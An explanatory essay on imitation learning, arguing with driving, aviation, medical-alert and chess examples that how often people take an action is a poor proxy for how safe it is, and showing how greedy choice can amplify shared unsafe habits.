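# When Frequency in Human Data Is a Poor Proxy for Safe Behavior

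## How learning from human data makes frequency a guide to action

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from records of people doing it. Engineers use it for cars, robot arms and chatbots, mostly because nobody can write down full rules for driving or conversation, while recording people is comparatively easy. A system trained this way tends to do what people usually did in similar circumstances. Much of the time that is also the safe thing to do, but an action's frequency does not measure its safety, and one can describe fairly exactly the conditions under which the two diverge.

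### From recorded driving to a policy

When a car approaches a pedestrian crossing, the *state* is the situation the driver faces, including the car's speed, the road surface, who is standing near the kerb and whether a parked van blocks the view. The *action* is what the driver then does, which here is to hold speed, slow down or brake hard. A *demonstration* is a recorded sequence of states and the actions a person took in them, such as one trip across town. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, written π(a|s) for action a in state s.

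Behavior cloning trains a policy to predict the recorded human action in each recorded state. Its usual form, which *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) describes as the most widely used imitation method, minimizes this average over N recorded pairs:

L(π) = −(1/N) Σ log π(aᵢ|sᵢ)

A pair adds nothing to the sum if the policy gave probability 1 to the person's action, and it adds more as that probability approaches zero. *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2022) derives the formula from the probability of a whole recorded trip, which is the product of the action probabilities and the chances that the world moves from one state to the next. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the action terms depend on the policy. Minimizing L therefore selects the policy under which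 the recorded trips were most probable.

Some invented counts for the crossing make the result concrete.

| State | Hold speed | Slow down | Brake hard | Total | Cloned policy (hold / slow / brake) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view, nobody near | 9,000 | 900 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.90 / 0.09 / 0.01 |
| Parked van hides the kerb | 160 | 36 | 4 | 200 | 0.80 / 0.18 / 0.02 |
| Child runs out from behind the van | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 / 0 / 1 |
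| Person lying on the crossing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ⅓ / ⅓ / ⅓ |

If p(a) is the recorded share of action a in a single state s, the average loss there is −Σ p(a) log π(a|s). This equals the entropy of p plus the KL divergence of π from p. The entropy measures how varied the drivers' choices were and does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and it is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal. The average loss is therefore smallest exactly when π = p, meaning that the policy gives each action its recorded share.

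In the van row, that minimum is about 0.57, using natural logarithms. A more careful policy that slows down 85 percent of the time, brakes hard 5 percent and holds speed 10 percent has a loss of about 1.93, so training would move it back toward holding speed.

*Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives the same counting rule and the convention in the last row, which assigns equal probability to every action in a state that never occurs in the data. Real systems are neural networks and keep no such table. They handle unrecorded states by their resemblance to recorded ones, which may or may not work well for a person lying on the crossing.

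### The same objective in language models

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) treats the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. In these terms, supervised fine-tuning, which further trains an existing model on a smaller set of chosen prompts and responses, minimizes the same −log π(a|s). Zhu, Xie and colleagues write the loss this way in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) and state that fine-tuning "essentially performs behavior cloning." *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) points out that the earlier and much larger stage of training on general text has the same form.

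*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes fine-tuning as often the first stage of alignment training, followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback. The later stages therefore start from a model trained to match the mix of responses in its examples.

The match with the crossing table is looser in one respect, because long passages of text almost never repeat word for word and most exact states occur only once. The model has to pool similar contexts, so the "recorded share" becomes a share across whatever contexts it treats alike. The weighting is unchanged, and importance is still not part of the formula. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), which deals with language models that operate websites, notes that within one response, a token in an executed action counts exactly as much as a token of filler.

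### Two frequencies

The crossing table contains two frequencies that are easy to confuse. One is how often a state occurs. The hidden kerb makes up about 2 percent of the records and the running child 0.03 percent. The other is how often people take an action in a given state. In the running child state, they brake hard 100 percent of the time. Someone who counted actions without considering the state would find hard braking in 107 of 10,203 records, about 1 percent, and might classify it as odd behavior.

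Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023), in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*, write the cloning objective in a form that keeps the two apart. Let d(s) be the share of the records in which the person was in state s. Cloning then minimizes

Σ d(s) × KL( human(·|s) ‖ π(·|s) ), summed over states.

A model trained on human data learns to match how often people take each action in a given state, and the states that appear most often count most toward its training loss. This weighting matters because real models share parameters across states and learn from finite data. A policy flexible enough to match people in every state would be unaffected by it. *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets* (Parekh, Nemlekar and Losey, 2025) shows that the loss splits into one term per behavior, each multiplied by that behavior's share of the data, so rare states get little weight.

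d(s) describes the states that people visited. Once the system acts for itself, its small errors carry it into states the demonstrators rarely reached, where it is more likely to err again. In the worst case, an error rate of ε per step produces a total loss that grows with ε times the square of the number of steps. Xu and colleagues measured this effect in a simulated hopping robot that learned from a single demonstration. The robot fell about 3 reward points short of the expert over 100 steps and about 2,500 short over 1,000.

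### Safety as expected harm

Safety should be defined here by an action's expected harm, which is the sum of each possible outcome's probability multiplied by its severity, and neither frequency measures this.

h(s,a) = Σ P(outcome | s,a) × severity(outcome)

Of two actions in the same state, the one with the lower h is safer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), this sense of risk entered risk analysis with an influential reactor safety study in 1975 and is now the standard technical meaning in many disciplines. The legal definition in the European Union's AI Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 3*, combines the same two quantities. Some philosophers find the technical definitions too narrow. On one alternative account, an event is risky if it happens in possible worlds close to ours, however improbable it is. Frequency in human data would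 measure this kind of risk no better than it measures h.

In the parked van example, suppose that drivers who hold their speed hit somebody once in 10,000 passes, with a severity of 100, and drivers who slow down hit somebody once in 100,000 passes, with a severity of 20 because the impact is gentler. The expected harm per pass is then 0.01 for holding speed and 0.0002 for slowing down, which is fifty times lower. L contains none of these four numbers, so the cloned policy would be the same if they were reversed and slowing down were the dangerous choice.

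The drivers' record would probably not show the difference either, because the chance of even one collision across the 160 passes in which drivers held their speed is 1.6 percent.

### The case for treating common as safe

Frequency is still a useful proxy for safety because most recorded behavior ends well. In the largest American study of everyday driving, volunteers drove their own cars, fitted with cameras and sensors, for one to two years each. Virginia Tech's *Researchers determine driver risks using large-scale, crash-only naturalistic database* (2016) reports 905 crashes involving injury or property damage in more than 35 million miles, or roughly one per 39,000 miles. A system that reproduced a randomly chosen minute of this driving in the same circumstances would almost certainly not crash.

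People also avoid dangers they recognize. Research reviewed in *Investigating speed-safety association* found drivers less prone to distraction in bad weather, in cities and on unfamiliar roads. The American driving data show a rough tendency for more dangerous behavior to be less common. Young's *Adjusted Crash Odds Ratio Estimates of Driver Behavior Errors* tabulates figures in which some secondary task, such as using a phone, appears in 52 percent of ordinary driving samples, while driver errors, such as speeding or failing to yield, appear in 9 percent. The errors carried substantially higher crash odds than the tasks.

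Familiarity also helps because people know the consequences of common actions in common states comparatively well. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that engineers can treat a machine part's failure rate as known when it comes from long, well-documented use, but have only expert estimates for a new type of component.

Frequency is often the best guide available, because demonstrations usually record states and actions without scoring the outcomes. Wagenmaker and colleagues cite a result that, without such scores, no method can guarantee a meaningfully smaller performance gap with the demonstrator than simply counting actions does. This gap shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. Some safety methods therefore use usual behavior as their reference point. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019), for example, estimates its baseline from counts of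 recorded actions.

Tesla relies on the same reasoning in *Article 39*, a filing that seeks European approval for its supervised driving system. The filing describes a neural network that learns to imitate "high quality and safe driving from humans." Tesla asks that the system be allowed to exceed the detected speed limit where that suits the surrounding traffic. It supports the request with a sample of European driving above the limit, in which the car went no faster than the median vehicle around it in 98 percent of the high-speed cases. Tesla also reports major collision rates 40 to 69 percent lower than those of its cars driven manually with active safety features. The lower rates are encouraging for imitation of *selected* driving, but a person supervises the system throughout, and Tesla concedes that it could not control for weather, traffic density or time of day.

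Frequency seems to carry real information about safety, but how much is a separate question. The accident-free hours in particular are weaker evidence than they look. A habit that doubled the average crash rate would still leave about 19,000 miles between serious crashes, so nearly every recorded hour of it would end well. The claim that people avoid known dangers also has limits. Hankey (2016), one of the researchers behind the American study, observed in *Distractions and emotions* that people know distraction raises their risk and choose it anyway for a huge part of their driving time. The mathematical result concerns the gap between the clone and the demonstrator, and a clone that closed this gap completely would reproduce the demonstrator's bad habits along with the good ones.

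### Where common and safe part ways

Crossing the two properties gives four cells, with one driving example in each.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Common** | Staying in the lane with eyes on the road | Looking away from the road to use a phone or touchscreen |
| **Rare** | Swerving or braking for an obstacle | Driving too fast for the conditions, though under the speed limit |

The bottom-right example is very dangerous but unusual. Young estimates its odds ratio at 71.5, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 36 to 136. The odds ratio compares how common a behavior was just before crashes with how common it was in ordinary driving. Because crashes are rare, it approximates how many times the behavior multiplies the risk of a crash. The coders marked speeding of any kind, including this one, in under 3 percent of ordinary driving samples. A policy that follows frequency will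 mostly avoid such speeding and mostly keep its lane, but frequency is a poor guide in the other two cells.

The top-right cell holds the *shared habit*, an unsafe action that many or most people take. Virginia Tech reports that drivers do something distracting more than half the time they are driving, and that distractions that take their eyes off the road more than double the risk of a crash. Some of the activities counted in that half are harmless, such as interacting with a child in the rear seat, which was associated with lower risk than the baseline. More data of the same sort will not help, because it will contain the habit in the same proportion.

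The bottom-left cell shows the problem of the *missing situation*. Nearly everyone brakes for a running child, so the action is common in that state, but the state is rare in the data. Parekh and colleagues note that driving datasets consist overwhelmingly of everyday conditions, with very few scenes such as pedestrians stepping out from behind something. In this case, more data would help if it came from these rare situations.

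A *distorted record* can pair an action with the wrong situation. According to *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), cloning matches the expert's performance when the inputs cover what the expert was acting on. If a driver slows because she hears children behind a van, but the car logs only video, the record shows her slowing on a street that looks empty.

Estimates of danger have similar problems. The original analysis of the American driving data gave speeding a single odds ratio of 12.8. Young found that this analysis had combined two very different behaviors, had compared speeders who often made other errors with drivers who made none, and had left distracted drivers in both groups. After correction, the odds ratio was 5.4 for exceeding the speed limit and 71.5 for driving too fast for the conditions.

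## Habitual errors that most operators share

Airline landings provide some of the best-documented examples of *habitual errors*, or shared unsafe habits, because airlines specify in advance what the crew should do and onboard recorders log what the crew did.

### Landing from an unstable approach

By a set height, often 1,000 or 500 feet above the ground, a landing aircraft should be on the correct path at the correct speed, with its wheels and flaps down and suitable engine thrust. Otherwise the approach is *unstable*, and most airline policies require a *go-around*, in which the crew adds power, climbs away and tries again. *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), the final report of a study for the nonprofit Flight Safety Foundation, puts the share of unstable approaches at 3.5 to 4 percent. Crews went around in only about 3 percent of unstable approaches.

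Out of 10,000 approaches, about 400 are unstable. Crews land from 388 of these and go around from 12. A model trained by behavior cloning on these records would give landing a probability of 0.97 when the approach is unstable. If it always took the most probable action, it would never go around.

Newer figures are similar. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *Approach and Landing Go-Around* (2022), which covers American flights from 2015 to 2018, reports that 97 percent of approaches were stable and that crews went around from 3 percent of the unstable ones. AIN's *Aircraft Go-arounds Are a Normal and Expected Outcome* (2026) gives 3 to 5 percent. Both draw on the same Federal Aviation Administration data program, so they do not independently confirm each other. The British Civil Aviation Authority's *Unstable Approaches Continued to Landing* (August 2026) warns that the number of unstable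 approaches that crews continue to a landing has increased.

The American team also measured the go-around rate for "egregious" unstable approaches separately and found it was 16 percent. So crews do respond to danger, and a cloned policy would learn some of that response, but it would still land five times out of six from the worst approaches in the data. The rise from 3 to 16 percent seems to me a better guide to where the danger lies than either figure is to what to do.

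All these counts depend on the definition of an unstable approach. According to Blajev and Curtis, the American program calls an approach unstable when it exceeds more than two limits, while most airline policies require a go-around when it exceeds one. Data4Safety's *Guidance for Identifying Unstable Approach with Flight Data* (2022), from a European program that tested its method on about 1.4 million flights, requires three criteria to classify an approach as unstable above 500 feet but only one below. More than 4 percent of approaches therefore probably break some airline's written rule.

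AIN reports a Civil Aviation Authority estimate that an adverse event is 80 to 100 times more likely when pilots continue an unstable approach. Adverse events include hard landings and tail strikes, which usually hurt nobody. Data in Blajev and Curtis allow a rougher estimate for runway excursions, in which the aircraft leaves the runway. Just over half of landing excursions over 16 years followed a fully stable approach, so a little under half followed the roughly 4 percent of approaches that were unstable. If the 2017 rates held throughout those years, an excursion was up to about 25 times more likely after an unstable approach (9,600 ÷ 388).

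The claim that going around could prevent 54 percent of all accidents deserves more caution. It comes from multiplying 65 percent, the share of accidents that happen during approach and landing, by 83 percent, the share that a go-around would have avoided. Blajev and Curtis first give the 83 percent for runway excursions, only one kind of landing accident, and they describe the underlying studies as somewhat subjective.

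### Why crews continue

The Foundation commissioned a consultancy, The Presage Group, to find out why pilots ignore a rule they know. In an online survey, the group asked 2,340 pilots, with a median of 10,000 flight hours, to each describe one recent event in detail. About half had both landed from an unstable approach and gone around in the previous five years. For these pilots, the researchers chose at random which event to ask about. The scores below are average answers on a six-point scale, where higher means more of the quality or stronger agreement.

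| | Recalled a go-around | Recalled landing while unstable |
|---|---|---|
| The instability was risky or unmanageable | 4.20 | 2.36 |
| Gut feeling for threats | 4.30 | 3.29 |
| Adjusting to threats | 3.28 | 2.43 |
| We made the right decision | 5.74 | 3.51 |
| The company supported the decision | 5.17 | 2.18 |
| The company criticized the decision | 1.48 | 2.22 |

*Inspiring the Decision to Go Around* (Smith, Jameson and Curtis, 2013) concludes that pilots who continue an approach are less aware of their situation, so they see less risk and land. The social setting also matters. Among pilots who recalled a go-around, 56 percent remembered somebody prompting the crew to make one, compared with 13 percent of those who had landed. The pilots who had landed gave their experience and their crew's competence as their main reasons. They also admitted to some peer pressure and to a reluctance to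 take on the work of a go-around.

The last two rows of the table suggest a further cause. Companies neither clearly backed nor clearly criticized crews who landed from an unstable approach. Smith and colleagues interpret this silence as *normalization of deviance*, in which a group comes to accept breaches of its own rules because nobody objects. A parallel survey of airline managers drew only 164 completed responses from 880 visits, which the researchers took as a sign that managers had disengaged from the subject. That inference is fairly weak, since people abandon surveys for many reasons.

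In a second experiment, 1,754 of the pilots stated how far an approach would have to deviate before they personally would go around. At 1,000 feet, more than 80 percent saw no need to go around when the aircraft was 10 knots above its reference landing speed. At 50 feet, nearly one in five still saw no need. They were stricter about the flight path, and by 500 feet only about 10 percent tolerated more deviation than the published limit. Pilots evidently consider some criteria more important than others, so at least some of the noncompliance comes from disagreeing with the rule rather than failing to notice the problem.

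I would not rely too heavily on the awareness explanation. Pilots were randomly assigned which memory to describe, not whether to land or go around, so the assignment evens out differences between pilots but not between approaches, and the approaches did differ. Those who went around were more likely to report wind shear (20 against 13 percent), a contaminated runway (12 against 6) and poor visual reference (19 against 10). Some of the lower perceived risk among those who landed was therefore accurate. The events were also about three years old on average, and a pilot who knows that the landing went well may remember less danger than there was.

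The habit is not universal. Blajev and Curtis mention a couple of airlines that put their compliance close to 100 percent, and the Commercial Aviation Safety Team found that carriers varied widely. A policy trained to imitate "professional pilots" could therefore go around nearly always or almost never, depending on which carriers' records the engineers had.

### Speed on open roads

Driving offers much larger samples. The Department for Transport's *Vehicle speed compliance statistics for Great Britain* (2025) uses 78 automatic counters, placed where drivers are free to choose their own speed. The figures for cars in 2024 were as follows.

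| Road | Over the limit | Over by more than 10 mph | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mph road | 43% | 4% | 30 mph |
| Single carriageway, 60 mph limit | 9% | 1% | 51 mph |
| Motorway, 70 mph limit | 44% | 7% | 68 mph |

The department expects the share across the whole network to be lower because it leaves out junctions, hills, sharp bends and speed cameras. The choice of sites matters even more for 20 mph limits. On those roads, 76 percent of cars exceeded the limit, but the few counters are mostly on through routes rather than the small residential streets where such limits are common.

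On 30 mph roads, 42 percent of cars exceeded the limit during the day and 56 percent did at night. A policy that copied the majority's choice to keep or break the limit would keep it during the day and break it at night. The department suggests that lighter traffic may explain the difference. Lighter traffic would make the extra speed less dangerous to other cars, but darkness makes pedestrians harder to see.

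How often drivers speed changes over time. On 30 mph roads, 51 percent of cars broke the limit in 2018, compared with 43 percent in 2024. A model trained on the 2018 recordings would copy the higher rate of speeding, even though driving at the same speed on the same road was no safer then.

The Colorado Department of Transportation's *Most Coloradans speed on highways, new CDOT report says* (2026) reports that 73 percent of residents say they speed on main highways at least some of the time. This is a share of people, whereas the British figures are shares of passing cars. Cloning depends on the records, and a habit that nearly everyone has can still appear in only a minority of them.

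Motion datasets, which record the paths of all the vehicles in a scene, allow finer checks than a roadside counter. Researchers translate a traffic rule into formal logic and test every recorded path against it. Maierhofer and colleagues did this in 2020 for German motorway rules, using drone recordings of real traffic. The formal rule needs careful exceptions. For example, a two-second following gap at 70 mph is about 63 meters, and a driver whose gap shrinks because another car cuts in needs time to restore it. A checker without that exception would count the driver as violating the rule. The violation rate in such a study therefore depends on the chosen exceptions as well as on how people drive, much as the count of unstable approaches does.

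### Rolling stops, programmed and learned

The law requires drivers to come to a complete stop at a stop sign, but many only slow to a crawl. Tesla's driver-assistance software has done the same for two different reasons, which commentators often confuse.

Tesla had earlier programmed a feature that let cars roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph if the software detected no moving vehicles, pedestrians or cyclists nearby and some other conditions held. The American road safety regulator objected, and in early 2022 Tesla recalled about 54,000 vehicles and disabled the feature with a software update. Tesla said it knew of no crashes caused by the feature. Engineers had chosen the behavior and written down its conditions, rather than having a model copy it from people, so they could remove it cleanly.

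Tesla turned to imitation later, in a version released to customers from early 2024 that replaced most of the hand-written driving code with a neural network trained on video of human driving. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) describes an earlier stage of the project. It says that the great majority of drivers creep through stop signs, and that human reviewers graded the video clips so that the network would learn only from good driving. Musk told the reviewers to look for what a five-star Uber driver would do. That standard would exclude a lot of bad driving but might not exclude rolling stops, because a passenger may well give five stars to a driver who rolls smoothly through an empty junction.

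Whether the learned system copied its violations from human drivers' habits is mostly unknown. In October 2025 the regulator opened an investigation into reports that Teslas using the system had run red lights and entered opposing lanes. Most drivers do neither in ordinary situations, so a shared human habit is not an obvious explanation. A perception error or an unfamiliar junction could lead to the same reports. Rolling stops would make a better test. Researchers could compare the system's lowest speeds at stop signs with those in its training clips, then see whether removing the clips of rolling stops changes its behavior.

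### Why the habits last

Experience mostly fails to correct dangerous habits because so few lapses cause harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driver meets two stop signs a day, and that rolling through leads to a collision once in 10,000 times, compared with once in 50,000 for stopping fully. Rolling through is then five times as dangerous.

| Time driving | Signs passed | No collision if always rolling | No collision if always stopping |
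|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 730 | 93% | 99% |
| 5 years | 3,650 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 years | 7,300 | 48% | 86% |

After five years, most of the drivers who always roll have a clean record. That record is weak evidence that rolling is safe, because it is only about 1.3 times as likely under the lower risk as under the higher one (0.93 ÷ 0.69). A driver who at first thought rolling equally likely to carry either risk should still give the higher one a 43 percent probability. Few people reason this way about their own driving, and 3,650 uneventful junctions feel like overwhelming proof.

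Immediate rewards also reinforce the error. Suppose rolling through a stop sign saves three seconds and the driver would give up 100 hours to avoid a collision. The added risk is then equivalent to losing about 29 seconds per sign on average, nearly ten times the time saved. Yet in 9,999 cases out of 10,000, the driver experiences only the three seconds saved.

Pilots get even less feedback. A pilot who flies 400 approaches a year for 30 years and matches the industry's averages will land from about 466 unstable approaches. If excursions follow one in a million stable approaches (an invented baseline) and 25 in a million unstable ones, this pilot has a 98.8 percent chance of never having an excursion from an unstable approach. The Civil Aviation Authority says in its notice, as quoted by AIN, that crews and organizations can mistake the lack of a bad outcome for proof that the margin was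 acceptable. In the Presage survey, pilots who recalled landing while unstable mostly described normal landings and rated reduced control on the runway at an average of only 1.45 out of 6.

But 43 percent of them also said that the event had changed their views on flying unstable approaches, compared with 21 percent of those who recalled a go-around. Pilots can learn from a frightening approach even when it causes no damage. This lesson is largely missing from the training data, which record the landing but not the pilot's regret about it.

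Discarding every recording that ends in a collision would not remove a habitual error from a dataset. In the stop-sign example, this would discard only one rolling stop in 10,000, so a policy cloned from the remaining recordings would roll through about as often as before. To remove the habit, someone has to label the action itself as unsafe, using knowledge from outside the individual recording.

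### Are common violations really unsafe?

So far I have treated breaking the rule as the error, but that may be wrong. Experienced people may break a rule because it is stricter than safety requires. If so, a model that copied them would be learning good judgment.

Evidence from aviation supports this. The Flight Safety Foundation says its own project researchers concluded that the established criteria, combined with the policy of always going around, had become unrealistic and unmanageable. Blajev and Curtis concede that the Foundation's guidance may encourage go-arounds from very low-risk approaches, and they propose revised criteria for airlines to try. The Civil Aviation Authority is firmer but still lets the captain land when a specific hazard makes going around riskier.

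Go-arounds carry risks of their own. Flight crews reported that one in ten has a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding one of the aircraft's performance limits. In a review of 64 go-around accidents and incidents between 2000 and 2012, Blajev and Curtis rated the go-around itself as high risk in 18 and moderate risk in 25, though they did not choose the cases at random. Air Canada's *Stabilized Approach, Landing and Go-Around (SALGA)* calls the go-around the most fatal phase of flight, by a factor of roughly 50 after normalization. Any rate per minute would look high because go-arounds are short, but the figure reflects real loss-of-control accidents.

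Full compliance looks less attractive given these numbers. If crews went around from all 400 unstable approaches in every 10,000 approaches, and one in ten go-arounds was potentially hazardous, there would be 40 potentially hazardous go-arounds instead of about one today. Most would be far milder than a runway excursion, and the rate might fall with practice, since crews now seldom go around. Still, the right comparison is between the expected harm of landing and that of going around from the particular approach the crew is flying. Blajev and Curtis essentially agree, saying that a crew should go around only when continuing is riskier.

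I think the objection is a valid criticism of the written rule, but it doesn't justify the 97 percent. Being slightly fast at 1,000 feet with a long dry runway ahead is probably fine. I find it much harder to believe that crews are right to land from 84 percent of egregious approaches. The pilots who landed were themselves lukewarm about the decision afterward. On average, they rated their agreement that it was right at 3.51 out of 6, compared with 5.74 for those who went around.

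Speeding also mixes small excesses with large ones. On 30 mph roads in Britain, 43 percent of cars exceeded the limit, but only 4 percent exceeded it by more than 10 mph. Estimates of the danger tend to come from more conspicuous speeding. Young's corrected odds ratio of 5.4 for exceeding the limit rests on video in which coders marked speeding of any kind in under 3 percent of ordinary driving. The American video coding and British roadside counts are not directly comparable, but a gap that wide suggests the coders did not mark most small excesses. Applying the 5.4 to a car doing 33 mph in a 30 mph zone would therefore be a mistake.

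Concluding that mild speeding is harmless would also be a mistake. *Nearly half of police forces record speeds of over 90mph*, from the RAC, a British motoring organization, cites government data that list speed as a factor in 43 percent of collisions and 58 percent of deaths. The collision figure coincidentally matches the 43 percent of cars that speed on 30 mph roads, but this does not show that speeding adds no risk. The counters sit where speeding is easiest, so the true share of speeding traffic is lower. Investigators also list speed as a factor only when they judge that it contributed, which can happen below the limit too.

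Wales adopted a stricter rule in September 2023, when it lowered the default speed limit on most built-up roads from 30 to 20 mph. According to the Welsh Government's October 2026 press release *Road collisions and casualties continue to fall*, collisions on 20 and 30 mph roads were 37 percent lower in April to June 2026 than in the same months of 2023. The lower limit probably caused some of the drop. But collisions fell by 22 percent between 2025 and 2026 alone, and the lower limit was in force in both years, so something else must have contributed.

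Another defense of common violations is that driving unlike everyone else causes collisions. A car that stops fully where others roll may surprise the driver behind, and a car moving well below the speed of traffic forces others to overtake. In these cases, how common a behavior is directly affects its safety, because safety depends partly on what other people expect. In its European filing, Tesla makes a version of this argument for exceeding the speed limit in faster traffic.

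The strength of the argument for conforming to other people's expectations depends on the road. On British 30 mph roads the average car travels at 30, and on motorways it travels at 68, so a car that keeps to the limit fits in. At the 20 mph sites, where three cars in four exceed the limit, it would stand out. The argument also weakens as automated cars become more common, because they would then be setting the expectations they were supposed to meet. And it covers only how other people react, so it gives no reason to copy a driver who looks at a phone.

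### When the rare action is the worse one

Operators who recognize that common actions can be unsafe may make the opposite error of trusting rare, cautious-looking ones. Medicine shows why this fails too. When a doctor prescribes a drug electronically, software may warn of an allergy, an interaction or a dose too high for the patient's kidneys. *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (Nanji et al., 2014) reports that doctors overrode 52.6 percent of 157,483 such alerts. Nanji and colleagues reviewed a sample of the overrides and judged about 53 percent of them appropriate.

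Doctors overrode allergy alerts and kidney-function alerts at nearly the same rate, 77 and 78 percent. Reviewers judged 92 percent of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12 percent of the kidney ones. At those rates, 1,000 alerts of each type would lead to about 62 allergy overrides and 686 kidney overrides that reviewers would not consider appropriate.

| Alert | Overridden | Appropriately | Inappropriately |
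|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 774 | 712 | 62 |
| Kidney function | 780 | 94 | 686 |

A model trained to predict the doctor's response would learn to dismiss allergy and kidney alerts about equally often. It would usually be right to dismiss the allergy alerts, since a recorded "allergy" may be an old stomach upset, but usually wrong to dismiss the kidney alerts. A model that always obeyed alerts would correct the kidney errors but deny hundreds of patients a suitable drug because of allergy warnings that their doctors had good reason to dismiss.

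## How training can turn a common action into the only action

A model trained to imitate those doctors would assign a probability of about 0.22 to obeying a kidney alert, because the doctors obeyed about one in five. If the system draws its responses at random according to their probabilities, it will obey about 22 percent of these alerts. Engineers often have the system make a *greedy choice* instead, always taking the most probable action, because this makes behavior repeatable and screens out odd actions. With greedy choice, the system would dismiss every kidney alert.

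Less common actions can also disappear during training. Some loss functions blend two actions into one, and some inputs let a model predict a person's next action from the previous one while learning little about the situation.

### Greedy choice

Greedy choice reduces the pilots' 3 percent share of go-arounds to zero, and it does the same to the 43 percent share of cars that speed on British 30 mph roads. Many systems use a method between random drawing and greedy choice. They raise each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is called the *temperature*, and rescale the results to sum to 1. At τ = 1 the policy keeps the recorded shares, and as τ approaches zero it becomes greedy.

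| Action and its recorded share | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.1 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Going around, 3% | 3% | 0.1% | about 0% | 0% |
| Speeding, all hours, 43% | 43% | 36% | 6% | 0% |
| Speeding at night, 56% | 56% | 62% | 92% | 100% |

With two possible actions, the effect of greedy choice on safety depends on whether the safer action is the more common one. Let p be the safer action's share and D the extra expected harm of the other action. Compared with always acting safely, random drawing adds (1 − p)D to expected harm. Greedy choice adds nothing if p is above one half and D if p is below it. Switching from random drawing to greedy choice therefore reduces expected harm by 0.43D in the all-hours speeding case. It increases expected harm by 0.44D at night, but by only 0.03D on the unstable approach, where pilots hardly ever took the safer action. The increase is largest when the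 riskier action has only a slim majority.

The loss is greater than 0.03D on the worst approaches, where crews responded to the danger by going around 16 percent of the time. Greedy choice removes those go-arounds too, because 16 percent is still below one half.

With three or more actions, the most common one may still be a minority choice, but a greedy policy will always pick it. Suppose 40 percent of drivers hold their speed near a parked van, 35 percent ease off and 25 percent brake. Although 60 percent of drivers slow down, the greedy policy always holds its speed. If the engineers had recorded "ease off" and "brake" as one action, a policy trained on the same drivers would always slow down.

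### When the majority does better than its members

Greedy choice resembles a vote among the people in the data, and voting can remove errors. If 11 people choose between a safe and an unsafe action and each errs independently with probability 0.3, the majority errs only when at least six of them do:

P(majority errs) = Σ C(11,k) × 0.3ᵏ × 0.7¹¹⁻ᵏ, for k = 6 to 11, ≈ 0.08

The vote cuts the error rate from 30 percent to about 8 percent. If each person errs with probability 0.7, however, the vote raises the error rate from 70 percent to about 92 percent. Larger groups strengthen both effects. With 101 people, the error rate falls below 0.01 percent in the first case and rises above 99.99 percent in the second.

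Chess is the best-known example of the favorable case. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models to continue written records of games from the website Lichess, using only players below a chosen rating. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set at three strengths. At a temperature of 0.001, which is practically greedy, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500, higher than any player they had copied. The models surpassed those players only at low temperatures.

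To see where the gain came from, the researchers used Stockfish to evaluate moves from 100 games by the first model. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the average estimated chance of winning from 37.8 to just under 40 percent, and the model chose Stockfish's top-rated move 30 percent of the time, up from 23 percent. The improvement was large in a few positions and small in most. This fits the idea that weak players manage reasonably well until they blunder, and that different players make different blunders.

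The accompanying theory sets out when this should work. A model that reproduces the recorded mix of players exactly can never beat the best of them, because its average result is the average of theirs, but a model that greedily chooses the most probable move can. One proof covers a single player who sometimes finds the best move and otherwise moves at random. Suppose a position has 20 legal moves, one of them best, and the player moves at random 90 percent of the time. The best move then has probability 0.145 and every other move 0.045, so the greedy model always plays the best move even though the player it learned from usually doesn't. Another proof covers several players who each play perfectly in different positions and randomly elsewhere.

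In both cases the mistakes are spread over many moves, so no single mistake can outnumber the right answer. But pilots who continue an unstable approach all choose to land, so a vote among them would never produce a go-around.

The theory also assumes that the training data cover every situation in the test. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) lists this condition alongside the requirement that the experts' errors be uncorrelated. The chess results hint at what happens when these conditions aren't met. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its training games were too alike, and they did find less variety of moves in common positions. They argue that a 1000-rated player may look like a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, while a 1500-rated player doesn't look like a 2000-rated player who makes them. With only three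 models to compare, this explanation remains a plausible guess.

Errors can be correlated even when people never influence each other, because some situations are hard for everyone. Suppose each of the 11 people errs 90 percent of the time in a quarter of situations and 10 percent of the time in the rest. Their average error rate is still 30 percent, but the majority errs in nearly all the hard situations and almost none of the easy ones, so its overall error rate is 25 percent instead of 8. We therefore can't tell much from an average error rate about whether greedy choice will help.

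Real demonstrators seem to err often and in recognizable ways. *Demonstration Sidetracks* (Fang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) analyzes recordings of 40 passers-by in a university building who used a game controller to make a robot arm fetch a jar and pour toppings onto ice cream. Each person had up to three minutes to practice and one attempt. Annotators marked every stretch in which the person explored the controls, made a mistake, paused for a second or nudged the arm back and forth to line it up. Although 33 people completed the task, the recordings contained an average of 14.48 of these "sidetracks" per person, which took up about 48 percent of the recorded time.

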